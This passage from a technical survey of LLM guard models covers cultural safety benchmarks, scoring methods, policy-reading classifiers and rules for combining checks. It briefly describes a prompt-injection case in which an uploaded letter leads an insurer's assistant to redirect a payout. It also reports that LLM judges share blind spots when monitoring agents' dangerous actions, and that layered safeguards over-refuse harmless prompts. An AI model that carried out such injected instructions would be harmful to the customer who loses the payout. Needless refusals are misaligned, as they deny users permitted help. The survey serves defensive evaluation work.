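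Tasawong and colleagues consider scores that exclude sensitive cases less important because handling those cases is the main challenge. That is reasonable, but it makes the counting rule matter more. They also found that guard models usually rate sensitive texts as clearly safe or clearly harmful. A deployer who planned to send uncertain cases to human staff would therefore see few cases flagged.

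### Building cultural knowledge into a guard model

The easiest remedy is to tell the model which country it is judging for. When Tasawong and colleagues named the country and told the model to consider its culture, the AUPRC of Gemma-SEA-LION, a general model trained on many Southeast Asian texts, rose by 7.3 points on norm-dependent prompts in local languages. GPT-4o's score fell by 1.5 points and Llama 3.3's by 2.7. Naming a culture apparently helps only if the model already knows something about it. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are old models, and newer ones may know more.

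Developers can train a guard model on cultural examples, but these are expensive to collect by hand. SEA-Guard, CultureGuard and IndicGuard rely heavily on synthetic or machine-translated data.

**SEA-Guard** comes from the team behind SEA-SafeguardBench. Language models wrote prompts on 53 cultural categories, taking on personas with a given country, age and sex. To label each text x, a model reasoned about it ten times and each time chose one of five grades, from safe (0) through sensitive (0.5) to harmful (1), with a step between each. If P(c) is the share of passes that chose grade c and s(c) is that grade's value, the harmfulness score is

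h(x) = Σ s(c) P(c).

Scores below 0.33 are labelled "safe", those above 0.66 "harmful", and those in between "sensitive". A text that five passes label safe and five label harmful scores 0.5, as does one that all ten label sensitive, so the average again does not distinguish a contested text from a delicate one. The variation also comes from repeated passes of one model, which at best roughly approximates disagreement among Thais. This method is over a hundred times slower than a single pass, so the developers use it only to prepare training data.

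The resulting dataset has about 870,000 examples per language. Native speakers checked a sample and found both the writing and the label poor in 8% of cases, mostly in Burmese. On the cultural parts of SEA-SafeguardBench, the largest SEA-Guard model averaged 80.0 on prompts and 74.3 on replies, compared with 78.0 and 72.8 for the best rival guard models in the same comparison. On norm-dependent prompts, SEA-Guard scored 59.7 in English and 61.7 in local languages, below Gemma-SEA-LION's 65.4 and 64.7 in earlier tests. Gemma-SEA-LION is a much larger model and generated SEA-Guard's training prompts. SEA-Guard scored well above it on replies.

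*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia adapted English safety data for other cultures. One language model found examples tied to a culture, and another rewrote them for a different one. For instance, a request for a joke about Jews became a request for a joke about Sikhs in the Indian version. Four models then labelled the rewritten text, and the developers kept it only if the majority label matched the original label. Finally, they used Google Translate to translate the remaining examples into eight languages.

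The matching rule keeps out labelling errors, but it also removes the examples that would show how cultures differ. If a remark is harmless in America but its Thai counterpart is offensive, the labels don't match and the rule discards the example. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that some rewrites were superficial and that a fixed list of harms may miss those specific to a culture.

Language coverage appears to have mattered far more than cultural rewriting. An earlier English-only guard model averaged an F1 of 64.2 across eight multilingual test sets. Training on plain translations raised this to 81.7, and cultural rewriting added only 1.1 points. Most of those test sets were not designed to measure cultural knowledge, so the benefit of cultural rewriting may be somewhat larger.

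**IndicGuard** (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) covers ten Indian languages and English. It is meant to address caste discrimination, tension between religious communities, and messages that mix languages. Its cultural examples come from CultureGuard's Hindi data, machine-translated into the other languages, so Tamil and Urdu speakers get norms that a language model wrote for India in general. One Marathi example applies the label "identity hate" to a request for help with an essay supporting the British Raj, which many history teachers would reject.

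On its own test set, IndicGuard's F1 is about 0.056 higher than CultureGuard's on average. More training in the test languages seems a likelier explanation for the gap than the cultural data. When Bramhecha and colleagues added the cultural data to the general training data, F1 across all the languages went from 0.820 to 0.821 on prompts and from 0.785 to 0.784 on replies.

The paper also reports that IndicGuard never refused a safe prompt on XSTest, a test of needless refusals. Its percentages are consistent only if the researchers counted 449 of the 450 prompts as unsafe, so the perfect score is based on one safe prompt. The standard version of XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. If the researchers used that version, the model refused 263 prompts, and at least 63 of them were safe.

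### When people in one culture disagree

A Thai royalist and a Thai reformer will want a guardrail to treat criticism of the monarchy differently, even if they share a language, a religion and a household. No threshold on a single score will satisfy both, even with better training data.

Raters from the same community often disagree. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, agreement within a community (intraclass correlation) was 0.81 for the Hausa but only 0.33 for the Xichangana. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which studies slurs reclaimed by the groups they target, argues that comparing insiders with outsiders misses the range of views within each group. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites research in which people's moral values predicted their safety labels better than their demographic group did. It still considers demographic groups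 a useful substitute for values, because asking every annotator about their values is expensive.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes disagreements caused by annotators' conflicting values from those caused by unclear policies or by mistakes, such as judging the prompt instead of the reply. Better instructions can fix unclear policies and mistakes, so a developer should rule those out before concluding that a culture is divided.

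Developers can at least report the disagreement that remains. *Jury Duty* recommends comparing a judge with several groups of people and publishing the differences. Those differences persisted even when the researchers gave the judge a cultural persona or examples of a group's ratings. *CuBEs* (2026) recruited at least five annotators for each of 12 cultures and reports how well they agreed within each culture. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) had only one annotator per country check its judge, so the check can't show whether people within a country disagree. Reporting disagreement helps a deployer choose a judge, but an inline check still has to handle each reply.

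With graded labels, the software could send a reply unchanged if its score is low, soften it if the score is in the middle range and block it if the score is high. This works only if the guard model can tell the middle range from the other two. SEA-Guard still does this poorly, although its scores follow human ratings of severity more closely than those of the rival guard models its developers compared it with.

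A local policy deals with the problem more directly, because the deployer decides which norms apply and writes them down. *PluriHarms* (2026), which treats disagreement about harm as information to keep, points to research on guardrails that follow user-supplied rules. The royalist and the reformer may still disagree, and one of them may dislike the written rule, but both can read it and complain to the people who wrote it.

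A deployer with a narrow purpose can often avoid the dispute. The insurer's assistant has no reason to discuss the monarchy. For condolences, the insurer could set the rule "no religious language unless the customer uses it first". A judge with access to the conversation can apply that rule without being told the widow's faith.

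## How is harm measured?

A check can apply the insurer's condolence rule by examining a reply's wording. But harm checks concern what a text could lead to, and wording is a poor guide to that.

### Toxicity and harm

A toxic text is rude or abusive enough to drive people out of a conversation. A harmful text could injure someone, or help someone to cause an injury, however polite its wording. Suppose the widow asks which of her husband's leftover medicines would be dangerous in a large dose. A courteous and accurate answer would score close to zero for toxicity but could lead to her death. "Your husband's paperwork is a bloody mess, but the policy pays out" would score higher but could at worst offend her. Threats and hate speech are both toxic and harmful, which is probably why people use the two words interchangeably.

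Harm checks can also flag harmless texts because they contain alarming words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that WildGuard, an open guard model that many papers use for comparison, wrongly flagged 23% of a set of harmless prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito".

What counts as harm depends on the policy. Roblox, a games platform, forbids 25 categories of content, including some that wouldn't injure anyone, such as profanity, spam and asking for tips. An insurer's list might include promising that a claim will succeed, which isn't on any general list of harms.

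### How a guard model produces a score

A guard model answers a question about a text. Shieldstral, a small guard model that the French company Mistral released in August 2026, is a clear example of the steps. As Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe it, software first assembles a prompt from three parts. For the widow's message they might be:

- **Instruction:** "Apply a strict standard. Flag borderline cases."
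- **Query:** "Does this message suggest that the writer may be thinking of suicide?"
- **Document:** her message, or her message together with the drafted reply.

A language model gives every word or word fragment a number that reflects how likely it is to come next. The software keeps only the numbers for "yes" and "no", and turns them into a score:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The value of s depends only on the difference between the two numbers. It is 0.5 if they are equal and 0.88 if z_yes is larger by 2. Calvi and colleagues count any value above 0.5 as a violation, but a deployer can choose another threshold.

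Many guard models write out a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with a category, while others use signals from inside the model they protect. *PGuard* (2026) describes one that can score a reply every ten tokens (a token is a word or part of one) as the model writes it, so the software could stop a dangerous answer partway through. Deployers that rent a model over the internet usually can't access those signals.

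A model's score can be read as the probability of a violation only if the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the texts it scores at 0.9 are violations. Researchers measure calibration with the Brier score, the average of (s − y)², where s is the model's score and y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise the Brier score most. A harmless text scored at 0.95 adds 0.90 to the sum, while one scored at 0.55 adds 0.30. In *Safety Reconstructed*, WildGuard and another leading model, Qwen3Guard, had worse Brier scores than the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, although their F1 scores were close.

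Calibration also doesn't carry over well from one product to another. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), which announces a competing guard model, points out that content varies by platform, so no single calibration suits them all. The insurer would have to check the scores against its own customers' messages before treating a score of 0.9 as a 90% probability.

### Models that never see the policy

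Most guard models learn a fixed list of harms from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how people label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under a policy, and developers then train a classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier isn't given the policy itself, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the deployer changes the rule, the developer has to retrain the classifier.

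Guard models can do very badly under an unfamiliar policy. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* reports a test of 2,872 conversations that Roblox's policy experts labelled under its 25 categories. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 3.5%, compared with 70.1% on WildGuard's own test prompts. WildGuard had 15.1%, compared with 88.9% on those prompts. Both models presumably let through much of what Roblox forbids because their training never treated it as a violation. The test includes 81 examples about political figures and 67 that direct users to other platforms.

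Roblox's own model, Roblox Guard 1.0, scored 79.6% on this test. Its developers call it "taxonomy-adaptive", meaning that it is designed to apply whatever categories a prompt contains. To teach it to do this, they trained it on more than 384,000 examples from many sources, kept each source's own categories, and varied the task format.

The 79.6% is weak evidence of adaptation, though. Much of the training data came from language models given a policy document that defined all the safety categories, so the model had been trained on something close to the test's policy. Without this synthetic data, the score fell to 20.3%, not far above WildGuard's. An older OpenAI test with different categories provides better evidence. The synthetic data raised the model's score on that test from 49.2% to 70.3%, but GPT-4o, a general model with no such training, scored 70.4%.

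An insurer that cares most about suicide would learn little from the Roblox test, because only 23 of its examples concern suicide or self-harm.

### Models that read the policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and a text to judge, reasons through the policy, and then gives a verdict. If the deployer edits the policy, the model judges the next message by the new version. OpenAI trained an internal version of the model by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements under a given policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for young users, written as prompts, that deployers can start from.

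Policy-reading would let the insurer write a rule against an omission, such as "A reply fails if the customer has hinted at not wanting to live and the reply neither asks about this nor offers a way to reach a person." A model given this rule, the widow's message and the warm draft has enough information to fail that draft. A fixed list of dangerous content would miss it, because the draft contains nothing dangerous. Published tests mostly check for content that shouldn't be there, so the insurer would need to write its own test conversations to find out how well such a rule works.

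OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of its launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computing. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate. It therefore often runs a small, fast classifier first and sends only the texts this flags to the slower reasoning model.

Applying several policies at once is harder still. In OpenAI's internal test, a text counted as correct only if the model got every policy right. McKay reports in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did this on 46.3% of texts, and GPT-5 on 43.2%. A model can score this low even if it is usually right on each policy. If its errors were independent, a model that is right 90% of the time on each of seven policies would get all seven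 right on only 48% of texts.

Shieldstral also takes the deployer's rule as input, but it is much faster because it doesn't generate written reasoning. A model can do well on most safety data by detecting anything unpleasant, so the developers had to train Shieldstral to use the question. They did this with contrastive examples, in which the text stays the same and the question changes. In one example, the text urges someone to wait until people are asleep and set the place on fire. The correct answer is "yes" when the question is about encouraging physical violence, and "no" when it is about a neighbouring category. A language model generated about 4.4 million of these examples from 73 narrow categories, and the developers added them to roughly 50 million others.

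Calvi and colleagues measured the effect on categories they had defined separately from the training categories. Before any safety training, the underlying model never reported a violation. Public data alone brought its F1 to 61.1%, with a precision of 90.8%, but its recall was only 46.0%, meaning it missed more than half the violations. The generated examples raised F1 to 84.4% and recall to 95.0%, but precision fell to 75.9%, so about a quarter of what the model flagged was not a violation. Blending several trained versions raised precision to 92.0% and lowered recall to 85.7%.

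On the final version of this test, Shieldstral scored 91.3% and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1%. Language models wrote the test texts and checked the labels. Each query is a single question, such as whether a text describes deliberate physical harm. The scores are good evidence that these models can tell similar harms apart, but weaker evidence that either could apply several pages of policy with exceptions.

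The developers also used a language model to remove public examples whose labels differed from the model's own. This removes mislabeled examples, but it probably also removes texts that reasonable people would label differently, as CultureGuard's matching rule did.

Newer "decision models" aim to apply long policies quickly. PolicyLM reads a policy and returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of several categories in one pass. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) recommends it for live chat. Zentropi's CoPE-B-S1 works in much the same way. According to Zentropi, when an ordinary model gets several questions in one prompt, its answer to one can sway its answer to the next, but asking them separately multiplies the cost. The company says it trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep its answers independent. On Zentropi's own benchmark of how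 faithfully a model follows a given policy, CoPE-B-S1 scores 0.766, up from 0.634 for its predecessor.

Developers don't agree on which models count as adaptive. Calvi and colleagues list Nvidia's older Nemotron guard model as non-adaptive, while *TRACE* (2026) describes it as accepting user-defined categories. A deployer can settle this by giving the model a custom policy and testing it on examples that only that policy would forbid.

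### Grades between safe and unsafe

Two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", are often too few. Qwen3Guard, a guard model with risk levels as well as harm categories (Qwen, 2025), has a middle grade, "controversial". Most tests have only two labels, so researchers have to count "controversial" as either unsafe (the strict reading) or safe (the loose reading).

The choice between the strict and loose readings matters more than most differences between rival models. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both for the largest Qwen3Guard. On users' requests, its F1 is 76.5% under the strict reading and 83.7% under the loose one. On replies, it is 81.3% under the strict reading and 79.1% under the loose one. The model's answers are the same in both cases. *PGuard* uses only the strict reading in its comparisons, while Calvi and colleagues average the two, so Qwen3Guard's place in a ranking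 depends partly on how the ranking handles the two readings.

Shieldstral has no middle grade, but the instruction in its prompt can set a strict, moderate or lenient standard. Its training paired strict wording with attempts to trick a model, where the harm is often subtle, and lenient wording with ordinary dialogue.

A severity grade measures how bad a harm would be, not how likely it is. A mild insult is certainly an insult, but it does little damage. A widow's remark to her insurer that she sees no point in going on may well be ordinary grief, but if it isn't, the harm could be extreme. A single number can't express both severity and likelihood. If a guard model gives her message a score of 0.3, the insurer can't tell whether that means a small chance of something terrible or a fair chance of something minor.

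One partial remedy is to score each kind of harm separately and apply stricter thresholds to the worst. An older moderation service from Mistral worked this way, and the example in its documentation sets the self-harm threshold at 0.1.

### Which guard models lead in late 2026?

No single model leads. In three papers from July to September 2026, developers report an average F1 of 84.9% for their own models, Shieldstral, REALGUARD and LLaDA-Guard. The identical scores are a coincidence, because each average covers a different set of tests. In each paper, another model scores the same or nearly the same. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard ties with Shieldstral, Qwen3Guard reaches 84.5% in the REALGUARD paper, and WildGuard reaches 84.8% in the LLaDA-Guard paper.

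Liu and colleagues give the fullest comparison of accuracy and speed. The table shows each model's F1 scores for detecting harmful requests and harmful replies, and the time it took per text.

| Model | Requests | Replies | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALGUARD (8B) | 82.8 | 81.6 | 57 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 83.7 | 79.1 | 64 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 76.5 | 81.3 | 64 ms |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 792 ms |
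| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.9 | 81.4 | 244 ms |
| WildGuard | 77.8 | 77.9 | 74 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.8 | 65.1 | 29 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 62 ms |

The top few scores are too close for their order to mean much, especially since the winner's developers ran the comparison. The gap below WildGuard is large enough to matter. Llama Guard 4 is newer and bigger than Llama Guard 3 but does slightly worse, so an upgrade won't necessarily help.

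GuardReasoner is slow because it writes about 270 tokens of reasoning before each verdict. REALGUARD starts from GuardReasoner and replaces the written reasoning with one or two rounds in which the model feeds its internal state back into itself as input. This makes it about 14 times faster with no loss of accuracy. If an auditor wants a reason for a verdict, a separate small model writes one from the conversation and those internal states. This explanation is a reconstruction, since the guard model never put its reasoning into words.

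For the standard harms, a deployer could reasonably choose among the models that score near the top, based on speed, cost and language coverage. For a deployer's own policy, gpt-oss-safeguard has the best published score and suits uses where a delay is acceptable. Shieldstral scores almost as well and is much faster. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Calvi and colleagues tested a large general model prompted with a policy. Such a test would have been useful, because a general model beat the specialised products on the hardest part of the Southeast Asian benchmark, and the insurer may already be paying for one.

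### Protect, a guard model with four adapters

Protect is the guard model of Future AGI, the company behind the tone and cultural sensitivity metrics described earlier. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) explain in unusual detail how they built it, so readers can see where its scores come from.

Avinash and colleagues started with Gemma 3n, a small Google model that accepts text, images and sound. They left its weights unchanged and trained four adapters, one each for toxicity, sexism, data privacy and prompt injection. An adapter is a small set of extra weights. It adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, to a table of the model's weights, W, so the model uses W + BA instead. If W has 2,048 rows and columns, it holds about 4.2 million numbers. B then has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they hold 32,768 numbers, less than 1% as many. A deployer can therefore keep one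 copy of the model and switch adapters to change the check, but the model must give four verdicts on a text that needs all four checks.

**Relabelling.** The training texts came mostly from public datasets. The developers found that many of the labels were based on keywords and ignored context. They had a much larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reason about each example and propose a label, and they reviewed samples of its work. Gemini proposed a different label for 20.9% of 48,218 texts. Of these changes, 9,738 (97%) were from fail (harmful) to pass (harmless), and only 341 were from pass to fail. If Gemini's labels were right, models trained on the old labels had been learning to flag alarming words. The developers were more cautious with images and kept every original fail label.

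Avinash and colleagues wanted a guard model that processes speech directly instead of reading a transcript. They made their audio examples by running labelled texts through a speech generator with different accents, emotions and background noises. Each recording kept the label of its text, so a sentence had the same label whether it was spoken angrily or calmly. This trains the model to ignore the voice, which helps it understand different accents but won't help it notice that a speaker is crying.

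**Output formats.** The developers trained each adapter in four versions, which gave only a label, reasoned before the label, explained it afterwards, or did both. The label-only version did best on toxicity and prompt injection, and explaining afterwards did best on sexism. Reasoning first did slightly worse than label-only in most comparisons, and the developers suspect that the model was overthinking. Roblox's researchers similarly found that training without written reasoning raised F1 from 79.6% to 82.3% on their own test, though reasoning helped on several public tests. These results weaken the case for guard models that reason, at least for small models and short rules.

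**Results.** The table gives F1 on failed cases, that is, for detecting violations, on the text part of the test set.

| Model | Toxicity | Sexism | Privacy | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | 82.7 | 95.0 | 74.7 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 93.2 | 66.1 | 79.6 |
| WildGuard | 68.7 | 92.0 | 57.7 | 87.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 37.6 | 44.3 | 55.0 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 3n, no adapter | 72.3 | 87.1 | 65.2 | 90.8 |

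Protect leads on everything except toxicity, where GPT-4.1 is slightly ahead. The paper also reports accuracy, and on that measure Protect is slightly ahead for toxicity, at 97.5% to GPT-4.1's 97.4%. Only 446 of the 6,007 toxicity texts are violations, so a check that passed every text would be 92.6% accurate, better than Llama Guard 4's 90.6%.

The comparison favours Protect in a way that the table doesn't show. The 48,218 relabelled texts make up both the training and test sets, so Protect was trained on Gemini's labels and then tested against them, while the competing models were trained on labels from other sources. If a dataset's annotators called a remark toxic and Gemini changed the label to pass, a competing model that agrees with the annotators is marked wrong, but Protect is marked right if it has learned to label as Gemini does. Avinash and colleagues left Gemini out of the comparison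 because it was the teacher model, but the same concern applies to Protect.

Protect's developers also chose the best output format for each category using the same test set on which they report the final results. This matters most for privacy, where the reported 74.7% comes from the version that outputs an explanation after the label, while the label-only version scored 69.3%. Protect would have ranked first with either version.

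The size of Protect's lead is therefore uncertain. The gain over plain Gemma 3n shows, however, that the adapters learned what the developers trained them to do. Checking whether that training was right would require new texts labeled by people who had no part in building Protect. An insurer could run this check with a few hundred of its own texts.

The version of Protect that returns a label first and an explanation afterwards takes a median of 65 milliseconds to label a text. The software can act on the label at once and store the explanation when it arrives about 0.6 seconds later. The toxicity and prompt injection scores above are for the version that returns only a label. In a separate speed test that limited every model to two tokens of output, Protect's median was 26 milliseconds, compared with 22 for WildGuard and 28 for Llama Guard 4.

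None of the four adapters is for self-harm. The toxicity adapter might catch an openly cruel reply to the widow, but a polite answer about her husband's medicines could well pass all four, because it is not abusive, sexist, a leak of personal data or an attack on the prompt.

### Harms that need more than one message

A check that reads only the reply can find a slur, a card number or a set of instructions for making a weapon.

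Other harms can be detected only by checking the request and the reply together. For example, "Yes, that would be enough" could be a harmless answer to a question about postage or a dangerous answer to one about overdosing on tablets. Guard models such as WildGuard and REALGUARD also detect refusals, which likewise have to be checked against the request. Most current guard models accept a request and a reply as a pair, but the deployer has to send both.

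A guard model sometimes needs the whole conversation to detect suicide risk, grooming or a harmful request that a user has split into innocent-looking pieces. The widow's later question about her own policy, for example, is alarming only in light of her first message. OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard can classify full chats. But most of the scores in this section come from single prompts or exchanges, so they don't measure how well a guard model connects remarks that are far apart. Longer inputs also take longer to process, which gives deployers a reason to send less of the conversation.

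Harm checks for assistants that take actions need to cover those actions too. *UniGuard* (2026) treats guard models for such assistants as a separate group and tests one, AgentDoG, that reads the record of what an assistant did as well as what it wrote. If the insurer lets its assistant update customer records, a thief posing as the widow could upload a letter that prompts the assistant to change the bank details on the policy and confirm the change with a courteous message. Every sentence in the exchange could pass toxicity and self-harm checks, even though the payout would go to the thief.

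## How are several checks combined into one decision?

Each check gives its own score, but the user gets only one reply, so the deployer needs a rule for combining the scores into one decision. Different rules can lead to different decisions from the same scores.

### Four rules and the widow's three drafts

Suppose the insurer's assistant drafts three replies to the widow: the brisk one about the claim form, the warm one that overlooks her remark, and a direct one that asks whether she is having thoughts of suicide. Three checks score each draft from 0 (no problem) to 1 (severe), and each check has a threshold of 0.5.

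- A guard model reads the widow's message with the draft and scores missed risk, meaning a failure to respond to a hint of suicide.
- A tone judge scores coldness.
- A cultural sensitivity judge reads only the draft. It marks down the direct draft because many cultures avoid naming suicide outright.

These are invented scores:

| | Brisk draft | Warm draft | Direct draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed risk | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
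| Coldness | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Cultural insensitivity | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The simplest rule blocks a reply if any check fails. Here it blocks all three drafts, because the brisk and warm drafts don't address the risk and the direct draft fails on cultural sensitivity. The widow gets a prewritten message instead. The rule is easy to explain, but a mistake by the least reliable check can block the best reply.

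The software could instead multiply each score by a weight, add up the results, and block the reply if the total is too high. With equal weights, the total is the average in the last row. If the threshold is again 0.5, the brisk draft fails and the other two pass. The warm draft has the lowest total, so software that sends the best-scoring draft would send it, even though its score for missed risk is nearly as bad as the brisk draft's. It passes only because it is warmer. If it were as cold as the brisk draft, its total would be 0.57 and it would fail.

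Changing the weights only partly fixes this. Let missed risk have a score h and a weight w, and let t be the threshold for the total. A reply with perfect scores for tone and cultural sensitivity passes whenever wh ≤ t, that is, when h ≤ t/w. With equal weights, t/w is 1.5, so such a reply passes even with the worst possible score for missed risk. Raising w to 0.8 lowers the limit to 0.63, which is still looser than the guard model's own threshold of 0.5. The insurer could keep equal weights and lower t to 0.17, which restores the limit of 0.5, but then the direct draft fails too. As long as tone has any weight, either a warm tone can offset some danger or a reply within the danger limit can fail because of its tone.

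A weighted sum makes more sense when the scores measure the same thing. For example, averaging two guard models' estimates of the same harm can cancel out some of their errors.

With a fixed order, the software applies the harm limit first, discarding every draft that scores above 0.5 for missed risk. It then uses tone and cultural sensitivity only to choose among the rest. The direct draft is the only one left, so the widow gets it despite its score of 0.80 for cultural insensitivity. Writing three drafts costs about three times as much as writing one, but with a single draft the tone score can't guide a choice, though it could still prompt a rewrite. The rule also depends heavily on the harm check. If the guard model had given the warm draft 0.45 for missed risk, the software would have kept that draft and chosen it over the direct one for its better tone and cultural sensitivity.

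In a cascade, a check that costs little to run decides the clear cases, and a more expensive model decides the rest. Suppose a small classifier checks only the draft for signs of self-harm, and drafts that score between 0.3 and 0.7 go to a guard model. The classifier might give the brisk draft 0.10, the warm draft 0.05, and the direct draft, which contains the word "suicide", 0.55. The brisk and warm drafts would pass immediately, although both are bad. The guard model would check the direct draft and pass it too, so the insurer pays for a closer check only on the draft that didn't need one. Running the classifier on the widow's message would work better. Her remark about seeing no point in going on would then send the exchange to the guard model, which would catch both bad drafts.

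| Rule | Brisk draft | Warm draft | Direct draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure blocks | Block | Block | Block |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Block | Pass, with the best total | Pass |
| Harm limit first, then manner | Block | Block | Pass |
| Cascade that starts from the draft alone | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A deployer can mix these rules. The insurer would probably do best with a fixed order, using a cascade that starts from the customer's message for the harm check.

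### How false alarms add up

The any-failure rule flags more good replies as the deployer adds checks. Suppose eight checks each wrongly flag 2% of good replies, independently of one another. The probability that a good reply passes all eight is 0.98⁸, or about 0.851, so the layer flags about 15% of good replies. In the earlier example of 10,000 replies, one such check raised 199 false alarms, and eight would raise about 1,485. For the whole layer to flag only 2% of good replies, each check could flag only about 0.25% of them.

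Real checks are seldom independent. The combined false-alarm rate would stay at 2% if all eight checks flagged the same good replies, and would rise to 16% if no two flagged the same one. Independence is therefore close to the worst case for false alarms, and overlap between checks reduces them.

Overlap is harmful when it comes to misses. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of harmful replies would both miss only 1%, but if they had exactly the same blind spots they would still miss 10%. For miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses, the share that both checks miss is

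p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap on 560 dangerous actions by AI agents, such as exposing passwords or destroying data. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both judges missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing a judge with 174 text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and the judge, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference.

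A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it improved the combined system. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that the combined judges had missed. The results also depended on how Yang counted the verdict "review", which passes a case to a person. One judge gave this verdict for 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those cases counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. The second figure applies to a deployer who has no one to review cases.

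These tests involved agents' actions, not chat replies, and nobody was trying to get around the checks. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in an area they weren't designed for. On another team's test, where every check missed most cases, the rules and judges missed more of the same ones. Still, the results suggest that a second LLM judge would add less protection than the insurer might expect. A plain rule would probably fail on different messages. For example, the software could require a crisis line's number in any reply to a message that contains certain phrases.

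Safeguards can also make mistakes together that none of them makes alone. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around a small 2023 model on 100 harmless prompts, written as counterparts to harmful ones. When the safeguards ran one at a time, at least one of them led to a refusal on 60 prompts. Independent safeguards with the same individual refusal rates would have refused 81, so these seven often refused the same prompts. When all seven ran together, the system refused 83 prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

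The main reason seems to be that two of the seven changed what the model read, and their effects combined. One added instructions that encouraged refusal, and the other ran several scrambled copies of the prompt and took a vote. Checks that only read text should avoid most of this. But a check that masks or rewrites text changes what later checks read, so the deployer needs to test all the checks together, on ordinary messages as well as harmful ones.

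### Setting thresholds from the cost of errors

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let M be the cost of missing a violation and F the cost of a false alarm. If a text has a probability p of being a violation, letting it through costs pM on average, and acting on it costs (1 − p)F. Acting is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If the insurer decides that missing a suicidal customer is 1,000 times as bad as showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it, the threshold for showing the number is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A phone call from a colleague takes staff time and may feel intrusive, so the insurer might judge a needless call to be 20 times as bad as a needless helpline number. The threshold for calling would then be 20/1,020, or about 2%. The same check needs a different threshold for each action.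 Both thresholds should be somewhat higher in practice, because the formula assumes that acting always prevents the harm.

The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, so that events scored at 2% happen about 2% of the time. This is hard to verify for rare events, because the insurer would need many thousands of labelled messages to tell a true rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%.

A more practical method is to count the errors on a labelled sample at several thresholds. In the earlier example, the check missed 5 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 199 good ones. Suppose a stricter threshold would miss 2 and wrongly flag 600. It would catch three more harmful replies but raise 401 more false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss is more than about 134 times as bad as a false alarm. This method doesn't require calibrated scores, but someone still has to decide how much worse a miss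 is than a false alarm.

The sample used to set a threshold should come from the deployer's own traffic. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one safeguard's threshold so that it would block 1% of general instructions. At the same threshold, it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their main test. A life insurer's customers often mention death, so a threshold set on general chat could also block many of their harmless messages.

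### When a cascade pays

Cascades are older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces them to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a layer that needed little computation quickly rejected most of the negative examples. The delivery company DoorDash now uses a cascade to check messages.

If every text goes through a cheap check at cost c₁, and a share p goes on to a second check at cost c₂, the average cost per text is c₁ + pc₂. This is less than sending every text straight to the second check when p < 1 − c₁/c₂. For example, if the first check costs a tenth as much as the second, using both saves money if fewer than 90% of texts go on to the second.

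*CT0* (2026), which describes a model for cybersecurity tasks, gives the same break-even point and shows how much a cascade can improve accuracy. When the fast stage handed over every case it scored between 0.3 and 0.7, 15% of cases went to the slow stage, and accuracy on the cases it kept rose from 94.8% to 99.6%. With a wider range of 0.1 to 0.9, the fast stage kept 60% of the cases and got all of them right.

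The band of scores sent to the slow stage should surround the threshold, which may be far from 0.5. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives an example with a threshold of 0.15. A margin of 0.05 on either side sends only the borderline texts, those scoring from 0.10 to 0.20. A margin of 0.15 sends everything from 0 to 0.30, and the slow stage then accounts for most of the waiting time. A suicide check with a very low threshold would have the same problem.

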